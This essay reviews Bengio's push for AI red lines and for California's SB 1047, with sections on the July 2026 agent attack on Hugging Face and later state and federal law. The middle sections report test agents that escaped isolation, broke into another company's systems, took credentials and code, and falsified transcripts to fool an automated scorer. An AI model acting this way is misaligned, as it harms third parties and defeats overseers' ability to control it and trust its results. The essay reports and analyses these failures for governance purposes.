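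The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit AI systems from having certain abilities, while those on power and weapons prohibit certain actions. A model able to carry out a ruinous cyberattack violates the red line on cyberattacks even if it never attacks anyone, but a model able to seize power violates the one on power only if it tries to.

### Did OpenAI's agents cross them?

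The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of this wording. Many of the tasks in OpenAI's cybersecurity test were impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with METR.

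OpenAI reported that the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

The agents crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, which covers any system able to cause serious losses on its own, whether or not it does. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and METR describes one agent that noticed that a key it had obtained could delete running Hugging Face servers. The agent cited the ethical risks in its reasoning and held back, so only its restraint prevented the damage. If the line covered only actual losses, it would be unclear whether the agents had crossed it, because nobody seems to have published a figure for what the attack cost Hugging Face, and the Beijing signatories didn't say how large a loss counts as "serious".

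The agents probably crossed the line on power seeking as well, but that depends on what "unduly" means. They collected credentials and access far beyond what their task allowed, and often acknowledged in their reasoning that this was out of scope. METR had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, and 66 showed a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. This crossed the line if "unduly" means without permission, but not if it means seeking power as a lasting goal, because almost all of the agents wanted information to help them pass a test. "Without authorisation" would have been better wording.

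Deception is the hardest to judge. Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, but these were small trials of a technique meant to fool an automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. That hardly amounts to "consistently" misleading OpenAI. But the agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they couldn't solve. If they had succeeded, OpenAI would have overestimated their skill at cyberattacks, and so misunderstood their capability to cross a red line. METR also can't rule out deception that it missed. The transcripts were so long that it delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

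The incident probably didn't cross the other two red lines. It didn't involve weapons of mass destruction, and METR's main findings include no sign that an agent copied itself. The agents did build better tools and ways of working together, but these probably don't count as improvement, because the Beijing signatories explained replication and improvement in terms of copying a system or creating a new one.

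Under the Ditchley rule, both models should have been shut down if they crossed even one line. After the attack, OpenAI voluntarily deactivated the internal research model that had carried out most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, remained available to the public. The public version runs with the safeguards that were removed for the test. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

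### The one-year forecast

The London signatories predicted in April 2026 that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. The forecast has four months left, and it doesn't specify which capabilities would count.

The forecast was mainly about how fast an existing ability would spread. Ten days before the meeting, Anthropic had restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Paris Peace Forum (2026) cites a measure of AI capability relevant to cyber risk that was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with an estimated eight months in late 2025. That is almost sixfold growth in a year, rather than less than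 threefold.

The Hugging Face incident supports half of the forecast, because it showed that AI agents can break into a well-known technology company without human direction. It doesn't show that an actor with minimal capacity could do the same, since OpenAI has far more capacity than that and was running an unreleased model with safeguards off. An amateur would need a comparable model without effective safeguards, most likely one with open weights.

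Hugging Face's defence suggests that open models are already useful for this kind of work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the job because of their safeguards, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Attackers can download such models too. The refusals also strengthen the London signatories' case for giving vetted defenders early access to the best models.

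Others expect slower change. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm commenting on a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, expects the most advanced operations to remain with highly capable states, while criminals and activists use commercial or open-source tools to improve what they already do. The public record so far fits this view better. As of early December 2026, no clear case seems to have emerged of a novice using AI for an attack that once required a state. But this is weak evidence, because much misuse never becomes public. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) covers the gaps in what is known. The forecast of faster change was also about access to capabilities, which could spread well before anyone uses them successfully.

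### Who would enforce the lines, and how could they check?

The scientists have agreed far more about what AI shouldn't do than about who would stop it. Their statements don't bind any government, and their main enforcement proposal is still the one from the Beijing dialogue, which is to exclude countries with weak rules from global markets. That could work on a small exporter, but it would have much less force between the United States and China, because the leading American chatbots aren't officially available in China and their makers have no market there to lose.

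An agreement also needs a way to catch cheats. Arms-control treaties could rely on satellites to count missile silos and on seismometers to detect nuclear tests from another continent. The largest AI training runs are also hard to hide, because they use so much power. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 200,000 chips draw 300 megawatts. But running a finished model might take only 200 chips, and that might be enough to cross a red line. Those chips would draw 0.3 megawatts, which a large office building could supply. An inspector who found them still couldn't tell from the outside what they were computing.

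The Venice signatories suggested independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip might record how much computing a training run used without revealing anything else about the model. It is difficult to make such records trustworthy to a rival government without giving away commercial or military secrets. The signatories asked governments and philanthropists to fund research into these methods, and a year later in Shanghai, IDAIS was still calling for verifiable red lines.

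The July incident suggests that much work remains before foreign inspectors could reliably monitor AI systems. OpenAI owned the machines and could read the agents' reasoning, but it let the tests continue after an alert in late June and didn't detect the attack until days after it was over. A foreign inspector would have much less information than OpenAI had.

### Signals from China

Chinese leaders have meanwhile said more in public about AI risks. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by warning that the world urgently needed a consensus on balancing development and security, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and the conference released an action plan with detailed safety proposals. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* judged that the details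 of the organisation were vague and that it was unclear how anyone would carry out the plan. A year later President Xi Jinping gave the keynote address himself, on global AI governance, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

Premier Li spoke the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, but governments take longer than a day to write a premier's speech, so the timing is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced it. Chinese interest in AI safety also predates IDAIS. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and reports that international forums and domestic priorities both contributed to the creation of China's AI Safety and Development Association. The dialogues may have helped build this interest, but they may also have resulted from the same scientists' efforts.

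The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects encouraging statements, including one that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That is close to what Bengio and his colleagues asked for at Ditchley Park. However, the institute favours a worldwide halt, and a collection of promising signals naturally leaves out the discouraging ones. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese AI companies would be a stronger signal, but Beijing doesn't appear to have made one.

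### A deadline and a speech

Bengio also supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025 and asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* list includes Adam Gleave of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI and Jie Tang of Z.ai, who both also signed the dialogues' Venice statement. Less than four weeks before the deadline, no such agreement is close. Even willing governments would have to agree on what words like "unduly" and "serious" mean before they could enforce the red lines, and the scientists haven't defined those words in the nearly three years since the Beijing dialogue.

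In September 2026 Bengio made his case to the UN Security Council. Unlike a meeting of scientists, the Council can impose obligations on every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it could set binding limits on AI only with the consent of both governments.

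## Why did Bengio support California's SB 1047, and what followed the veto?

In 2024 neither Congress nor the UN was close to limiting frontier AI, so Bengio backed a state bill in California, where many of the companies that build it work. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

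### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In June 2024, a researcher at RAND, a think tank, told TIME that no existing system would qualify.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere.

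Take a developer who spends $150 million on computing power to train a model. Suppose an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time. The money buys 75 million chip-hours, or 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, so the bill just applies. At $3 an hour it buys only 7.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer owes nothing under the bill despite spending the same amount. If the bill does apply, these are the main duties:

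| When | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against skilled attackers, build the ability to shut it down fully, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy |
| Before release, or any use beyond training and evaluation | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records that outsiders could replicate, and add safeguards. If the risk is still unreasonable, don't use or release it |
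| Within 30 days of that first use | Send the state attorney general a compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
| Every year | Review the protocol, renew the statement and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted audit report |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general |
| At all times | Let employees take safety concerns to the state without retaliation, and run an anonymous internal channel |

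If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30% for later violations. For this developer, the limits would be $15 million and $45 million, which are small compared with a $500 million disaster. The state could also sue for damages, which was probably the stronger deterrent.

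### What the August amendments removed

Wiener weakened the bill in mid-August to win over its critics. Nathan Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He removed perjury charges for false safety certifications. Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, only to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

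The most important change was to the penalties. The earlier version let the state fine a developer for breaking the rules even if no one had been hurt. In the final version, a developer who skipped the tests risked a court order, but no fine unless the lapse caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic, which had opposed the bill, now said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to VentureBeat.

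### Bengio's case

Bengio made his case in a letter of 7 August, before the amendments. He signed *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They warned that AI could help people attack infrastructure or build weapons, and that some catastrophic risks might emerge within years. Companies had promised many of the bill's measures, but they had strong commercial reasons to break those promises. The four professors called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it didn't require developers to get a licence or anyone's permission.

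One of their arguments is poor. They wrote that if the risks really are science fiction, companies should have no problem with being accountable for them. But a company that is certain its model is harmless still has to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers.

On 15 August Bengio answered Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had attacked the bill in *Fortune*. His reply, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), also appeared in *Fortune* and added that legal duties would put competitors on an equal footing. This is a better argument, because a company that keeps a voluntary promise is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. *Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated the article but didn't explain what that involved. The office later cited the article as evidence of support for the bill, so it is best read as part of the campaign.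 Li wasn't disinterested either. TIME reported that her start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill.

### The objections

Li (2024) argued that developers can't predict every misuse of their models and would become defensive if they were liable for it. She thought start-ups and universities would suffer most. Bengio replied that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. That limit addresses most of the concern about small developers, and Li conceded that academic models fell below it.

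Bengio had a weaker answer to Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Bengio and his co-signatories replied that the law would apply to anyone doing business in the state, and that no large company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. Moving headquarters would not have exempted a company from the law, but a company could stay in California and withhold one product, as Lofgren noted Meta had just done with an AI model in Europe.

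The dispute over open models was more serious. Li claimed that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that without open models "AI start-ups will just die", as The Nation (2024) reported. Mozilla (2024) asked for changes in a joint letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, both of which publish open models. The critics were wrong about the bill's kill switch requirement, which covered only copies that the developer controlled. TIME reported that this exemption was already in the bill when Li's article appeared.

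Liability was a real problem, though, because a developer also had to take reasonable care that released copies wouldn't help cause a critical harm, and it can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would remain a significant burden even after the changes. Bengio more or less accepted this, writing that for much more advanced open models compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise", and that a democratic process should decide which risks are acceptable. The bill would therefore have discouraged some open releases, and whether that counts against it depends on how dangerous the models are.

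LeCun thought advanced AI models weren't very dangerous. When more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, he accused them of having a "distorted view" of AI's near future, which he attributed to inexperience and overestimates of their employers' lead. This explanation doesn't fit Bengio, who had decades of experience and didn't work for an AI company. Lofgren objected more carefully that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people.

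Lofgren was right about the evidence in 2024, but there is more now. According to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as attackers and tested four leading chatbots. All four helped them draw up usable plans for a bombing and for attacking the power grid, and each plan took less than 12 hours. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a plan, and some of the information may have been available elsewhere, which the bill would have excused. Still, the misuse Bengio warned about is less hypothetical than it was when Lofgren wrote.

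Many opponents also wanted the federal government to handle the issue. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". OpenAI argued in its opposition letter that federal authorities were best placed to weigh open against closed models, because the choice affects investment rules and export controls. Bengio agreed that federal rules would be better but didn't expect Congress to pass any. More than two years later, Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI safety.

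### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) rejected several of the opponents' arguments in his veto message. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress didn't act. He objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which was based on cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

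The *Science* paper's figures partly support Newsom. They imply that better chips and training algorithms together cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of 3.5 each year. A model that costs $300 million to train one year could therefore have an equal costing about $86 million the next, below the bill's $100 million threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations in the definition, but the dollar threshold could have risen only with inflation. A defender of the bill could reply that the first model to reach a dangerous ability is usually expensive, so the state would still have had some warning. But that is a reason to let the agency change the dollar threshold too, which Newsom could have requested.

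Newsom also complained that the bill ignored where people use a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. That objection makes sense for a hiring tool but not for weapons, since a general-purpose chatbot on a recipe website may still be able to explain how to culture a pathogen. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had raised neither objection while lawmakers could still change it.

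### Who grades the homework?

SB 1047 was much weaker than the licensing, halting powers and safety cases that Bengio had called for in *Science* three months before his letter. It would have given no one the power to approve a model in advance. The developer would have written the safety protocol, chosen the tests and judged the results. If the attorney general disagreed, he would have had to show in court that the developer had broken the law.

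Bengio wrote in *Fortune* that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", which fits awkwardly with his praise, one paragraph earlier, for the bill's reliance on companies' own assessments. The bill's audits would have partly resolved this tension, since an outsider would have checked every year whether the developer had met its duties. But the bill didn't ask the auditor for a second opinion on whether the model was safe. Companies would still, in effect, have graded their own homework, with a penalty if they did it carelessly and someone got hurt. Bengio has since moved closer to the position in his quote. The Logic reports that he wants independent auditors or insurers to assess developers' products, because regulators lack the expertise to do it themselves.

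In April 2025 Bengio supported an even milder California bill, SB 813, by signing a letter from Fathom (2025) with Hinton, Lessig and Russell. Under the bill, the attorney general would accredit private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those who did would get some legal protection. They would no longer be the only judges of their own safety, but they would also avoid some of the liability that Bengio had argued for strengthening in the *Science* paper. The signatories wrote that they might disagree about what AI policy should be, so the letter is better evidence of the compromises Bengio would accept than of the policy he wanted. SB 813 doesn't appear to have become law.

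### What California and New York passed instead

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Li, to propose "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Wiener drew on their work for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

In ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, an official at the Future of Privacy Forum predicted that other states would copy SB 1047 or do something similar. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, without the ban. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

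| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut down | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
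| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 kept the whistleblower protection that Bengio and his co-signatories had specifically praised. It also added a requirement that companies send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. It dropped nearly every provision that could stop a release. Under SB 53, our developer with the $150 million model would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and most of the law would not apply to it if its revenue were below $500 million. Newsom had objected to a threshold based on size and cost, but SB 53 relies on size and revenue.

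### Washington catches up

In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a pause on state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. AI companies have kept asking for a pause. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout lists federal override of state laws and immunity from laws against collusion among their demands.

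With no federal statute, the Trump administration now decides case by case which models companies may release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who calls this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". It has no written rules, but it is closer to licensing than anything in SB 1047, which opponents had criticized as heavy regulation.

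*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress to regulate advanced AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, a form of licensing that SB 1047 did not include. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to the *Science* paper's proposals, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

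In October 2026, Bengio and Lessig proposed four measures of their own to Congress in *The Economist*. The first concerned antitrust law, which makes it risky for rival companies to agree to slow down. That month, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, although they also want a way for companies to hold safety talks. Their concern is reasonable, since companies allowed to agree to delay a model might also agree on prices. An exemption limited to safety talks with officials present would address much of that concern.

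OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). SB 1047 would have legally required annual audits from 1 January 2026, a year earlier.

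### Did the veto look worse within a year?

In their August 2024 letter, Bengio and his co-signatories said that removing the bill's basic measures would be a historic mistake, and that this would become "even more evident within a year" as more capable systems appeared. Such systems did appear, including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with extra protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But nothing that met the bill's definition of critical harm seems to have happened by that autumn, and an opponent could have argued then that California had lost nothing by waiting.

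The second year after the veto was worse for the bill's opponents. On 16 November 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* reported, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 1047 would probably have strengthened the state's case. It would have required reasonable care from before training began, and a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested actions demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The agents in the attack also copied private code. Under the bill, the state could have called this theft and sought a penalty based on the cost of training.

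Even so, the bill might not have prevented the attack. Its ban on using unreasonably risky models exempted "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. California would have had to argue that the evaluation was unreasonable because it reduced safeguards and left the agents able to reach another company's servers.

The prediction was more accurate as a forecast about politics. In November 2026, the law professor David Rubenstein (2026) was still arguing in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states should protect their citizens unless Congress acts, much as Bengio had. Some members of Congress now propose licensing frontier models, although members had earlier asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which did not include licensing.
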